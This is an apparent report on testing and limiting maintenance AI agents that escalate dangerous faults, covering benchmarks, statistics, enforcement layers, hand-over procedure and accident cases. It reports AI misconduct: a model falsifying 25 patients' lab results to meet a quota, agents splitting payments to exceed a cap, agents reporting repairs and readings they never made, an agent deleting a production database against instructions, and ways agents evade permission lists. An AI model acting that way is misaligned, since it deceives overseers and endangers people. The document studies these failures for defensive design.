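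Newer models vary widely in how often they break rules under pressure. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave 12 models tasks in which breaking a rule would help them meet a performance target. A panel of language models found deliberate violations in none of Claude Opus 4.7's runs and in 62.8% of Grok 4.20's. In one run, MiniMax M2.7 overwrote the laboratory results of 25 ineligible patients to fill a clinical trial's daily quota. Each must-escalate case should therefore have a second version in which an order ships on Friday and the production manager wants no stops. The correct response in both versions is to escalate.

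If several agents share the work, the plant has to test them together. In *EAIR* (2026), agents dealing with a simulated customer shared a $40 quarterly cap on payments, and each could approve up to $20 on its own. They exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, in 47 of them through several payments that were each permitted. Similarly, maintenance agents could each postpone the same pump repair by a week, as permitted, until it is a month late.

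Finally, some test cases should leave the agent's message unanswered, for example because the supervisor is on leave or never opens it. The agent should try the next person on the list before the deadline and should never treat silence as approval. If nobody on the list answers, it should follow the default that engineers have set for the machine.

### Score what the agent did

The agent needs a scheduling tool that creates, moves and closes work orders, and a notification tool that sends messages to named people. Both should record every call and its time in a log the agent can't edit. Evaluators score the agent from this log because its own account is unreliable. AssetOpsBench found that many agents claimed to have finished work they hadn't.

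An agent can also describe a danger correctly and then fail to act on it. One of the models in the healthcare test named the symptoms of an overactive thyroid but asked for clarification when it should have escalated. ChatGPT Health identified an asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of respiratory failure, then recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A grader who read only the explanations might have given both systems credit for spotting the danger.

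The test copy of the scheduling tool should accept dangerous requests, including requests to postpone a proof test, which the live tool should refuse. If the test copy also refuses them, the result shows that the block works, but not what the agent would have done without it. The agent should also get the same instructions in the test as it will in the plant. Zheng and colleagues listed "escalate" among four possible actions in every prompt, which is a stronger hint to escalate than a notification tool among dozens of others.

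| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Missed escalations | Share of must-escalate cases with no message before the deadline, for each level of severity |
| Needless escalations | Share of the other cases in which the agent sent one to a person |
| Delay | Time from the evidence reaching the agent to the message, compared with the time left to act |
| Right recipient | Share of messages that went to someone with authority over that decision |
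| Adequate content | Share of messages that gave the machine, the danger, the evidence and the decision needed |
| Contradictory action | Share of warnings after which the agent still treated the case as safe |

Ordinary code can calculate all of these except adequate content, which someone who knows the plant should judge. Contradictory actions are easy to overlook. Suppose the agent warns the supervisor about the seal, then schedules the bearing job for day 45 and closes the alarm. Anyone who opens the maintenance software will see a routine job with a date. A plant should count this as a missed escalation, even though the agent sent the warning.

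A single score that combines the measures depends heavily on the weights. Zheng and colleagues gave one point for a correct decision and subtracted one for a needless escalation and five for a missed one. If they had counted a miss a hundred times as heavily as a needless escalation, as in the harmless-gas version of the compressor, a system that escalated everything would have outscored every model they tested. That includes the versions with added text rules, which still missed 12–24% of the required escalations. A test report should therefore give the measures separately and include the results of always escalating, so that readers can see whether the agent does better.

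### Test many alerts at once

In a plant, one power dip can set off dozens of alerts. A related study shows why testing cases one by one is not enough. In *Evaluating LLM Adaptation Strategies in Physical Security Operations*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Lindberg and Christiansson (2026) simulated a control room that sends security guards to alarms in Gothenburg. They compared fixed rules with an open language model, gpt-oss-120b, that received instructions alone, with worked examples, or with similar past cases.

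In each of five runs, all four methods passed all eight tests of single situations, such as a panic alarm or a site for which no guard had the keys. The researchers then sent 100 alarms in clusters to 30 guards. The simulator rejected any impossible action, such as dispatching a guard who was already busy.

| Method | Rejected actions | Average response time | 95% of responses within |
|---|---|---|---|
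| Fixed rules | 2.3% | 10.3 minutes | 23.2 minutes |
| Plain instructions | 18.9% | 15.7 minutes | 46.2 minutes |
| With worked examples | 1.8% | 13.3 minutes | 37.2 minutes |
| With similar past cases | 14.4% | 13.8 minutes | 34.2 minutes |

In the worst cluster, the simulator rejected 26.6% of the actions that the model took with plain instructions. Worked examples nearly eliminated these errors, but with 200 alarms, the version that used them was the only one that left some unresolved. Its orders were individually valid, but it kept redirecting guards who were already travelling to an alarm. With plain instructions, the model had 180 actions rejected in the same test and still cleared every alarm. A maintenance test that checks only whether each message is well formed could miss a similar failure, such as an agent that keeps reassigning one technician among three urgent faults.

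The thesis is about dispatching guards, not handing a decision to a person. Its simulations included no false alarms, and every guard could be reached. The researchers ran each clustered test only twice and each larger test once, and they did not check whether differences were statistically significant, so small differences in the table mean little.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose the agent escalates every one of 100 dangerous cases. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)^100. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so a miss rate of up to 3% is still compatible with the perfect score at 95% confidence. In general, with no misses in *n* independent cases, the upper limit is about

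3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who hadn't yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30. With 3,000 cases and no misses, the limit is 0.1%. For a plant with 20 dangerous alerts a month, a 3% miss rate would mean about seven missed a year, while 0.1% would mean one every four years or so.

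Test cases have to be independent, so variations on one story don't count as separate cases. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs, but these were two versions each of 40 scenarios. Li, Fung and colleagues therefore used 40 cases to calculate the upper limit on its violation rate and got 8.8%. Treating all 80 runs as independent would have given 4.5%. The rule of three gives 7.5% for 40 cases because it uses a one-sided limit, while the 8.8% is the upper end of a two-sided interval.

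ChatGPT Health's results depend even more on a few scenarios. The tool underrated the emergency in 33 of 64 responses, but all 64 came from two medical situations, and 28 of the 33 errors came from the asthma case. It made no such error in 128 responses to four textbook emergencies, such as stroke. Similarly, a plant that runs 100 variations of the ammonia bearing case would learn a lot about that bearing but little about relief valves, so it should count the separate hazards in its test rather than the runs.

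Few plants could write 3,000 independent dangerous cases. Even if one did, the limit would apply only to faults like those its engineers thought of. A bench test of a few dozen cases can therefore rule out a poor agent, but no bench test can establish that misses are rare enough for the agent to be the only safeguard.

### Rare dangers, many needless calls

A test in which half the cases are dangerous can also misrepresent the workload. Suppose an agent escalates 95% of dangerous cases and 5% of the others. In a test with 100 of each, 95 of its 100 escalations would involve dangerous cases.

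Suppose the plant gets 10,000 alerts a month, of which 20 are dangerous. The agent escalates 19 of them and misses one. It also escalates 5% of the 9,980 harmless alerts, or 499. Technicians then get 518 escalations a month, about 17 a day, and only 19 of them (under 4%) are dangerous. Technicians might stop taking the dangerous ones seriously, which is a separate problem.

For half of its escalations to be for dangerous faults, the agent could escalate only about 0.19% of the harmless alerts. By the rule of three, a test would need around 1,600 harmless cases with no needless escalations to show a rate that low. In the healthcare test, the text rules made the models escalate 7–17% of the cases that didn't need it. At that rate, this plant would have about 700 to 1,700 needless escalations a month.

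These figures also show why F1, a common summary score, is unsuitable here. Trinh and colleagues used it to combine, with equal weight, the share of gaps that agents asked about and the share of their questions that were relevant. It sensibly penalizes an agent that asks 50 questions per task. At the plant, however, the agent above would score about 7%, while an agent that caught ten of the 20 dangerous cases and made ten needless escalations would score 50%, despite missing ten times as many dangerous cases.

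### From the bench to the plant

Replaying old data is the easiest next step. The plant feeds the agent past sensor readings and work orders in the order they arrived, and hides everything written later, including the report on the failure. Months when nothing went wrong are useful too, because their thousands of harmless alerts let the plant estimate how often the agent escalates needlessly. Past failures are few, though, and a replay can't respond to the agent. For example, it can't supply a gas reading that nobody took at the time.

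Next, the agent can run alongside the staff without authority to act. It receives live data and records what it would have done, but its scheduling and notification tools are disconnected. Staff shouldn't see its decisions during this comparison, or they may start to copy them. If the agent identifies an immediate danger that the staff have missed, a reviewer who sees both sets of decisions has to step in.

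The reviewer should examine every disagreement without assuming that the staff were right, because people also postpone safety work, as the North Sea backlogs show. Cases that both the agent and the staff let pass are harder to find. With 20 dangerous alerts in 10,000, a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. Reviewing all the quiet alerts from machines in the hazard analysis makes more sense.

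This stage also takes a long time to produce strong evidence. At 20 dangerous alerts a month, the plant needs five months without a miss to bring the upper limit down to 3%, and more than 12 years to reach 0.1%. It needs longer if several alerts come from the same fault.

Drills with seeded faults can add dangerous cases and test parts that the bench test leaves out, such as the staff rota, the phone numbers and the night shift. An engineer feeds a recording of a damaged bearing into the monitoring software and measures how long the right person takes to respond. During the drill, the machine's protection system has to stay connected to the real sensor, and a technician should watch the real vibration on a separate instrument. Someone who knows about the drill must end it before a crew opens the casing.

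An escalation route can fail unnoticed, as a shut-off valve can, so the plant should repeat these drills as it repeats proof tests. A wrong phone number would go undiscovered for six months on average with yearly drills, but only two weeks with monthly ones.

### Test again after every change

Newer models aren't necessarily safer. Li, Fung and colleagues compared models with their predecessors in nine product families and found that the violation rate fell in five and rose in four. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the comparison used only 40 scenarios per model.

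New instructions can have a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues added to the prompt a checklist of danger signs and a statement that missed escalations were worse than needless ones. The largest model then escalated 68% of the cases that required it, up from 52%. Gemma-3-4B's rate dropped from 64% to 52%, because it responded with requests for clarification in cases it had previously escalated. A plant should therefore repeat the bench test after any change to the model, the instructions, the tools or the alert limits.

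The plant should compare the old and new versions of the agent case by case. If each missed two cases out of 100, the totals are the same, but the new version may have missed the ammonia seal case that the old one caught. Some cases should stay hidden from whoever adjusts the agent, who could otherwise tune it to the test. Trinh and colleagues keep 100 of their 300 tasks private. The plant also has to know when the model changes, so it should ask its vendor to keep the model version fixed and announce any update before installing it.

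## How are limits enforced, and what should a hand-over contain?

Testing can't rule out missed escalations, so a plant also needs limits that hold when the agent is wrong and a hand-over procedure that works when the first person called doesn't answer.

### A rule in the prompt is only a request

The quickest way to limit an agent is to add a line such as "never postpone a proof test" to its prompt. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement because it relies entirely on the model to comply. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete, the command would have failed. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, reports that three small models with a list of permitted tools in the prompt still selected forbidden ones in 4–37%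 of tasks designed to elicit this. They never did so when software hid the forbidden tools.

Software outside the model can restrict a maintenance agent in at least four ways.

| Limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent reads the compressor's vibration data but can't write to its controller | It misreads the data and gives bad advice |
| List of permitted actions | It can book an inspection but has no command for bypassing a gas detector | It reaches a forbidden result through permitted commands |
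| Cap on change | It can postpone a cooling-water pump repair by seven days in total | Seven days is too long for this particular fault |
| Approval before release | Its order to open the compressor stays locked until a supervisor signs in and approves it | The supervisor approves without looking |

Common practice is already close to read-only access on the plant's control network. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from cyber-security agencies in seven countries, describes language models as typically running on business networks, possibly with data exported from the plant. An agent there can't open a valve, but the due date of a proof test is often stored in a business database, where read-only access to the controllers doesn't protect it.

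A list of permitted actions needs similar care. Suppose the agent has no command for postponing a proof test but can close and create work orders. It could close the test as a duplicate and create a new one with a later date. The limit should therefore apply to the result, so the software should reject any command that would leave the shut-off valve untested after the due date. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the limits or the label that marks a job as safety-critical.

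When rules conflict, their order matters. *Agentao* (2026) describes software that answers each proposed action with "allow", "ask a person" or "deny". It checks fixed safety rules first, and a broad permission can't cancel a restriction set for a particular task. Permission to reschedule any job in the compressor house would not override a restriction on rescheduling the proof test. If no rule covers an action, the answer should be "ask a person".

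Caps also require the software to keep a record of earlier actions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes a monitor outside the model that tracks messages, commands and their results. Such a monitor could measure every delay from the original due date and add up the delays from all agents.

Strict enforcement needs a precise rule. Baracaldo distinguishes rules that ordinary code can check, such as a list of forbidden words, from vague ones, such as a ban on hateful speech, which need a model to check them and come with no guarantee of enforcement. In maintenance, code could check "escalate if vibration exceeds the alert level on a machine containing ammonia" but not "escalate anything that looks dangerous." The vague rule is still worth keeping in the prompt because it may catch a case that nobody thought to define.

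None of these limits can prevent a missed escalation, because a permission check runs only when the agent tries to act, and an agent that overlooks the seal may do nothing. Ordinary software should therefore check the sensor data directly for the must-escalate conditions and send the message if the agent hasn't.

### What a safety layer refused on a real plant

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change settings on a working plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber, and several research groups use it daily. In each of 14 runs, the agent had a goal, such as raising the chamber temperature by 0.6 °C, and could change one setting.

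Every command passed through a safety layer made of ordinary code. The code checked whether the setting was on the list for that run, whether the value was in range, and whether a person had recently changed anything on the plant. It then capped the size of each step, the hourly change, and the total change, and enforced a waiting time between changes. If the command passed, the code wrote the value, read it back to confirm it, and logged it. It also logged refused commands.

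The layer refused 25 of 61 commands. Fifteen named a setting that the run didn't allow, nine exceeded the cap on total change, and one was too large a step. Joo and Kim hadn't told the agents which setting they could change or what the limits were, so the refusals don't show that the agents disobeyed instructions. Eleven of the 15 forbidden attempts were reasonable, because they concerned the chilled-water setting, which should be adjusted together with the supply-air temperature according to the plant's notes. An agent that understands a plant will try everything connected with its goal, so better knowledge may well lead to more forbidden commands.

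The agents reached the target range in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight humidity runs succeeded within 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs within about an hour. One of the remaining two ended after five refusals in a row, and in the second the agent sent no command for three hours. Both started with an unusually warm chamber, so they don't show whether the target was reachable. The software restored the original setting after every run.

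This is good evidence that an agent can do useful work inside hard limits, but weaker evidence about safety. The layer could not assess whether the 36 commands it accepted were wise, and the rule that gives people priority was never tested because nobody else changed a setting during the runs.

The agents' reports were much less reliable than the layer. In at least four runs, agents reported changes they had never made. In one, the agent sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. It saw twice that the setting hadn't moved and attributed the difference to the plant.

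With GLM-5.2, a large open model, 24–68% of the factual claims in a run had no support in the evidence available at that point. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the share was 4–19%, although GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models marking the claims. Joo and Kim conclude that the layer's log should be the official record. Likewise, a statement in a hand-over such as "I have informed the supervisor" should be disregarded unless the messaging system has logged the message.

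### Trying an action out before using it

A cap limits the size of a change but doesn't show that the change will help. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) adds a trial run. After a fault, one language-model agent plans a way back to normal operation and another turns the plan into commands. A simulation of the plant then runs those commands with the fault present. Ordinary code checks the result against operating limits, recovery time and interlocks, which are automatic blocks on dangerous combinations of actions. The code either approves the plan or returns it with the reasons for rejection. If no plan passes in time, a separate safety system takes over.

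Vyas and colleagues tested this only on simulated plants. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs with a fault in a set of mixing tanks and in 28 of 30 with a faulty chemical reactor. The older GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41 and 23. (The published totals for the tanks, 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, seem to include ten runs without a fault.) When the reactor's cooling valve was stuck almost closed, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only four of ten runs. Feedback did not lead to success in any run where its first proposal had failed, so letting an agent try again does not replace handing over to a technician.

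The researchers count a run as a failure if the safety system had to take over. That is a fair measure of the agents' performance, but for someone standing next to the reactor, it is a success when the software stops a bad plan.

The trial run can test a plan only against faults that somebody has modelled, a limitation Vyas and colleagues acknowledge. If the compressor's simulation included a worn bearing but no seal, a plan to raise the load could pass the trial run even though it would break the seal.

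A system for computer-controlled machine tools has no comparable check. In *LLM-based multi-agent system for autonomous maintenance process of machine tools*, Park, Cho and colleagues describe agents that look up an alarm in the manual, turn the instructions into steps and click through them on the machine's control screen. The researchers tested one alarm, invented for the experiment, which an operator could clear by registering a missing program. The "selected alarms" that the system reportedly handled automatically are therefore not a list of permitted alarms. The design is meant to handle unfamiliar alarms too, and Park and colleagues say it still needs safeguards to block unsafe operations.

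The agents produced the right steps in 76.6% of tests but found the right place on the screen in only 23.3%, and a click that misses may land on another button. Clicks are also harder to safeguard, because a permission check can refuse a command called "bypass gas detector", but a click gives it only a pair of coordinates. Agents that work on hazardous equipment should therefore use named commands instead of a mouse.

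### The hand-over in order

The closest published procedure, NE 178, covers requests in the opposite direction, from outside software to a plant. It is a recommendation by NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industry. *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) explains it from a draft, and Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* reports that the final version is out. A server confirms who sent the request and checks it against the plant owner's rules. A second server checks that the plant is ready, and it can refuse if required staff are absent. If a request involves several changes, the plant makes all of them or none. The servers timestamp and store every request and reply.

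A hand-over to a person can borrow these checks, but it also has to deal with somebody who doesn't answer. For the ammonia compressor, it could run as follows:

1. Hold any conflicting action. The software locks the bearing job booked for day 45 and tonight's planned increase in load. It also locks any job that would take the standby compressor apart. Emergency stops, inspections and repairs to gas detectors stay available.
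2. Choose the recipient. The software takes the name from the staff rota and a table of who may decide what. If nobody on shift has both the authority to stop the compressor and the knowledge to judge the seal, a supervisor gets the decision and a refrigeration technician gets the inspection.
3. Send the message through a channel that the person will notice at that hour. At night this probably means a phone call.
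4. Require acknowledgement. A delivered or opened message doesn't count. The recipient signs in and accepts the case, and is then responsible for it.
5. Move to the next person when time runs out, whether the first hasn't accepted the case or has accepted it and not decided. The software tells the first person that the case has moved, so that two people don't give conflicting orders.
6. If the list runs out, put the machine into the safe state that engineers chose in advance. The plant's control system does this on a signal from ordinary code, because an agent shouldn't be improvising at this point.
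7. Record the decision with the evidence shown, the name, the time, the reason and any conditions.
8. Return control. The person who decided releases each hold, and the software enforces the conditions. If the supervisor allows the compressor to run until Friday with a gas reading every four hours, a missed reading reopens the case.

NE 178 recommends that plants automate the readiness check as far as possible, without human involvement. This makes sense for a routine request within agreed limits, but a reserved decision needs a person even when every automatic check passes.

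The record matters because, as CISA notes, regulators may require an audit trail of AI-driven decisions, which can be difficult to produce. The agent also needs to know the outcome. Joo and Kim found that agents used lessons from past incidents when the prompt included them but seldom looked for them, calling the search tool in only four of 80 diagnosis trials. If the supervisor's conditions are only in the logbook, the agent will probably plan without them.

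### How long each person gets

The time limits should come from the fault's P-F interval, which has to cover three things: the time the fault may go unnoticed, the hand-over, and the work of making the machine safe. The hand-over can therefore take at most

*H* = *PF* − *D* − *S*

where *PF* is the shortest P-F interval that engineers consider credible, *D* is the longest time a detectable fault may go unnoticed, and *S* is the time it takes to make the machine safe. An average P-F interval would be the wrong choice, since roughly half of all faults develop faster.

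Suppose a leak at the compressor's seal could grow from detectable to dangerous in 24 hours. A technician checks the seal with a gas meter every eight hours, and stopping, isolating and emptying the compressor takes six hours. This leaves 24 − 8 − 6 = 10 hours. If the person in charge needs four hours to arrange an inspection and decide, six hours remain for finding someone to take charge. With three people on the list, each gets two hours to accept the case.

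If the leak could become dangerous in 16 hours, only two would remain for the hand-over. The decision alone takes four, so phoning people faster wouldn't help. A permanent gas detector beside the seal would cut *D* to almost nothing and bring the total back to ten hours. Without one, the plant would have to make the compressor safe first and then let people decide whether to restart it.

People have longer to decide about the bearing, which under the bell curve has a 1% chance of failing within about 13 days. If a new bearing takes nine days to arrive and one to fit, and nobody orders it until the supervisor has decided, the supervisor must decide by day 3. But the system is allowed to order parts without approval, and if it does so at once, the supervisor has until day 12. Cheap, reversible preparations are a good way to give people more time to decide.

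### The message for the compressor

The last gas reading at the seal was at 06:00, and the vibration passes its alert level shortly before 14:00. A leak that became detectable just after 06:00 could be dangerous by 06:00 the next day, so the crew has to start making the compressor safe by midnight. The message might read:

> To: shift supervisor. Sent: 14:00. If you don't accept this case by 16:00, it goes to the duty engineer.
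>
> Decision needed by midnight: Can ammonia compressor 2 keep running with a damaged bearing?
>
> Danger: A worn bearing could break the shaft seal and release ammonia into the compressor room.
>
> Evidence: Vibration at 180 hertz, which suggests a pitted outer ring, has risen for five weeks and passed the alert level at 13:52. The gas detector on the wall reads zero, but is too far from the seal to pick up a small leak.
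>
> Uncertainty: The bearing has about a 23% chance of failing before the shutdown on day 45. There is no forecast for the seal, which could fail first.
>
> Time left: If the seal began to leak after the 06:00 reading, work to stop and empty the compressor has to start by midnight.
>
> Not checked: The seal since 06:00, whether the vibration sensor is loose, and whether compressor 1 can take over (it has an open work order).
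>
> Options: (1) Send a technician with a gas meter to the seal, then decide. (2) Start compressor 1, then stop and empty compressor 2. (3) Stop and empty compressor 2 with no standby, which will let the cold store warm up.
>
> On hold: Tonight's load increase, the bearing job on day 45, and all work on compressor 1 except getting it ready to run. A new bearing is on order.
>
> If nobody accepts by 20:00: The control system will stop and isolate compressor 2 and call the site's emergency contact to have it emptied.

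The line about what nobody has checked is the easiest to leave out and probably the most useful. Without it, a supervisor could take the wall detector's zero reading as proof that the seal is sound. The agents in *Narrow and Deep* often invented readings, so ordinary software should fill in the readings, times and open work orders directly from the plant's records. The model can write the sentences around them.

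The 20:00 deadline leaves the last person on the list four hours to inspect and decide before midnight. With this deadline, the plant may stop the compressor unnecessarily, but losing an evening of production is acceptable when three people in a row haven't answered.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

The default in the message is to stop the compressor, but whether that is safe depends on the rest of the plant. If compressor 2 is the only one working, stopping it ends the cooling. The liquid ammonia elsewhere in the system slowly warms, its pressure rises, and a relief valve may eventually open and release gas. Stopping at 20:00 is still right if engineers have calculated that the vessels can go two days without cooling, but if the vessels can go only two hours, stopping could cause the release it was meant to prevent.

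The default therefore has to depend on the state of the plant as well as on the machine, as in these invented examples:

| Machine | Default if nobody answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compressor, standby running | Stop and isolate it | Cooling continues |
| Only working compressor | Reduce its load, keep people out of the room, call the emergency contact | A stop could raise the pressure elsewhere |
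| Pump that cools a reactor | Start the spare pump and cut the reactor's feed, but keep the damaged pump running | The reaction could overheat |
| Fan that clears ammonia from a room | Keep it running and bar entry | A stop would let gas collect |

In the study by Vyas and colleagues, the agents running a simulated reactor took a middle course. When deposits reduced the reactor's cooling and the temperature kept rising, they lowered the inflow so that the reaction produced less heat, and the reactor kept running at a lower output.

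A default can also fail. The spare pump may not start, or the plant may have changed since somebody wrote the table. Staff should rehearse each default during drills, and the software should check that the equipment a default needs is available before relying on that default. If the spare pump is in the workshop, that alone should trigger an escalation, because the plant has lost its fallback.

### Who may overrule whom

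The protection system takes priority over every command, so neither an agent nor a supervisor can override a trip once it has started. Changing a trip beforehand is a reserved decision. While a technician is working on a machine, the lock that keeps it switched off also takes priority over every command.

People who want to make the plant safer come next. A technician who smells ammonia should be able to put the compressor into its safe state without approval from the supervisor or the software. The supervisor may disagree, but shouldn't be able to order a restart alone, especially with a production target to meet. If two people disagree about whether to keep the compressor running, it should stay in the state engineers have defined as safe until someone outside production decides.

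The agent has the least authority, so it may repeat a warning, add new evidence or send the case to someone more senior, but it shouldn't reverse a person's decision. If the supervisor lets the compressor run and a technician then finds gas at the seal, the software should reopen the case at once, with a new deadline.

A supervisor can reject the agent's advice but shouldn't be able to lift its limits by telling it to ignore them. The agent can't verify a sender's identity or authority from a chat message, so it can't tell a real order from one that falsely claims to come from the plant manager. Approvals should work like the first step of NE 178, in which the sender proves their identity to the server. The server can then check both who is approving and whether they have the authority to do so.

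There is some disagreement over who should set the limits. Panigrahi (2026), in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, argues that operations managers should set them, because software vendors and IT departments don't know the consequences of a missed or needless escalation on a particular production line. Panigrahi is an executive at a company that sells software to manufacturers, and the article is an opinion piece, but the point about local knowledge is sound. However, operations managers also benefit from fewer interruptions, so the person responsible for the plant's safety functions should have to approve any limit that affects those functions.

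All these restrictions apply to the agent's connection to the plant. A technician needs a separate connection, such as a stop button wired directly to the machine's controls, that works even when the agent, the permission software and the messaging system are all down.

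## Do people act correctly on the warnings they receive?

A hand-over procedure can bring a warning to the right person, but that person still has to understand it and act on it. Investigators traced how people handled warnings before two accidents, a train derailment in Ohio in 2023 and a helicopter crash in the North Sea in 2009. Neither accident involved a language model, but both began with the kind of fault that predictive maintenance looks for, and a sensor detected each fault before the accident.

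### East Palestine: a correct response, too late

On 3 February 2023 a wheel bearing on a Norfolk Southern freight train overheated near East Palestine, Ohio, and the axle broke. Thirty-eight cars derailed, eleven of them carrying hazardous materials. Railroads use trackside detectors to measure the temperature of each passing bearing. A healthy bearing runs 20–25°F hotter than the surrounding air, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024).

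The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which led the investigation, published the readings from the last three detectors the train passed.

| Detector | Miles since the previous one | Bearing temperature above the air | Alarm to the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebring | – | 38°F | None |
| Salem | 11 | 103°F | None |
| East Palestine | 19 | 253°F | Hot bearing |

Norfolk Southern's rules required a crew to stop and inspect a bearing that was more than 170°F hotter than the air, and to take the car out of the train above 200°F. At Salem, the difference between the bearing and air temperatures was already at least four times that of a healthy bearing, but below both limits. The reading triggered only a low-priority alert to an analyst in the railroad's offices. At East Palestine, the detector radioed an alarm to the crew at once. The Federal Railroad Administration notes that the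 engineer was already slowing for an expected red signal. He or she braked harder, but the axle failed before the train could stop.

The crew understood the alarm and obeyed it. The temperature measurement and the alarm threshold failed. The NTSB concluded that the detectors gave misleadingly low temperatures because they sense the outside of a bearing, not its interior, and that these readings and the railroad's procedures left the crew without enough warning. The routing of alerts also contributed, since the only person who could have seen the Salem alert was not on the train.

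The threshold mattered more because the detectors were far apart. Between Sebring and Salem the bearing heated by about 6°F a mile. At that rate it would have passed 170°F about 11 miles after Salem and 200°F after 16, but the next detector was 19 miles past Salem. A rule requiring the crew to stop after a steep rise between two detectors could have caught the bearing at Salem. It would also have stopped some trains with healthy bearings, and a railroad has to decide how many such stops it will accept.

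Norfolk Southern has since installed 187 more hot bearing detectors and 17 acoustic ones, which listen for damage, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *NTSB identifies key safety issues in Norfolk Southern’s Ohio derailment*. Closer spacing gives a railroad more chances to catch a fault before it causes a failure, as more frequent inspections do for a plant with a short P-F interval, but it also produces more readings that someone has to judge.

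### G-REDL: two teams with different pictures of one fault

On 1 April 2009, the main gearbox of a Super Puma helicopter (G-REDL) broke up on a flight from an oil platform to Aberdeen, and the rotor came off. All 16 people on board died. *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011) traced the failure to a fatigue crack in one of eight small gears in the gearbox's epicyclic module.

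The helicopter's monitoring system had vibration sensors and chip detectors. A chip detector is a magnet that catches metal fragments in the oil and registers a warning when they bridge its contacts. The system stored its data on a card, which engineers read after each series of flights.

On 24 March, eight days before the accident, the system recorded 667 warnings from the epicyclic module's chip detector. Nobody saw them because the card had not closed down properly, and in that state the ground station displayed no alerts. An alert appeared the next morning, after the helicopter had left on its next flights. The pilots who had just flown it had noticed nothing abnormal, so the operator, Bond Offshore Helicopters, let those flights continue and withdrew the helicopter for inspection when it returned. The lost day probably made little difference, since Bond still had a week before the accident.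 Jarvis and Sleight could not establish why a detector designed to register a trapped particle only once had produced hundreds of warnings.

The first inspection found no particles. Later that day another engineer removed the epicyclic detector and found a flake of metal, 2.88 by 0.8 millimetres. He did not think it was unusual, because Bond had replaced the rotor head on 1 March and the same job had left harmless particles in other helicopters. His inference was reasonable, but the flake had come from the gear that was about to fail.

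Bond still took the flake seriously enough to plan a replacement gearbox. Its engineers had also noticed an abnormal vibration trend on a different gear, and they treated the two signs as one complex problem that required help from the manufacturer, Eurocopter. Eurocopter later found that the vibration trend was an error in the ground station. Jarvis and Sleight think that if the engineers had found only the flake, they would probably have followed the maintenance manual without consulting anyone. The manual told them to remove the epicyclic module and examine a ring of magnets inside it for more fragments. Instead, the false warning led them to consult Eurocopter, which led them away from the correct procedure.

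Bond's engineer remembered telling Eurocopter's monitoring specialist on the phone about a particle on the epicyclic detector. The specialist understood that Bond had found several particles in the main module, a different part of the gearbox, and passed this on by word of mouth to a colleague with mechanical expertise. Eurocopter also believed that Bond had completed the inspection described in the manual. Bond believed that the email it received at 17:23 listed everything it needed to do.

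The email did not mention where the particle had been found or the inspection of the magnets. It recommended a work card for identifying particles and said that Bond did not need to ground the helicopter if it found nothing abnormal. Nobody used the formal reporting procedure for such queries.

The work card described the types of particle in words, without photographs. The engineers decided that the flake was silver or cadmium plating, which the card listed as unimportant, and Bond cancelled the gearbox replacement. They had misidentified the flake, but identifying it correctly might not have saved the helicopter. The card allowed a gearbox with steel particles to return to service if they covered less than 50 square millimetres and staff monitored it closely for 25 flying hours. The flake covered about 2 square millimetres. Bond chose to check the chip detectors between flights for the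 next 31 flying hours, and found nothing.

Those clean checks were weak evidence. The magnets inside the module trapped debris before it could reach the other detectors, and vibration monitoring was poor at detecting damage to this type of gear. The skipped inspection was probably the best remaining chance to find the damage, although Jarvis and Sleight say only that it might have revealed more particles.

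On the last flight, the chip detector registered a warning about three minutes before the oil pressure collapsed, but this helicopter model had no cockpit display for it. The co-pilot reported by radio that the aircraft was serviceable, and two and a half seconds later the crew received their first warning. The rotor separated about 20 seconds after that.

Bond now requires staff to confirm every phone call in writing and to submit technical queries in writing, with the findings, the work already done, the manual references and, where possible, pictures. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch records that a European directive required operators to inspect the epicyclic module for particles and fit a modification to improve chip detection.

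If the message had included a line about what nobody had checked, as in the hand-over for the ammonia compressor, Eurocopter would have known that the module was still closed. A language model could have helped by writing up the phone calls for both sides to confirm. Without that confirmation, a written record of "main module" would only have made the misunderstanding look more official.

### More alerts, less attention

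Bond's engineers had seen harmless particles before, which made a dangerous one easier to dismiss. The problem is more extreme in control rooms. HSE found that two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion in 1994. That is one every two or three seconds, too fast for them to read the alarms, let alone decide which mattered.

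Engineers use two main documents to judge whether an operator is getting too many alarms. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British-based industry body. ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation in the United States. Their figures for one operator are similar:

| Situation | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running, acceptable | Fewer than one alarm in 10 minutes | About one in 10 minutes, or 150 a day |
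| Normal running, manageable | One in 5 minutes | At most two in 10 minutes, or 300 a day |
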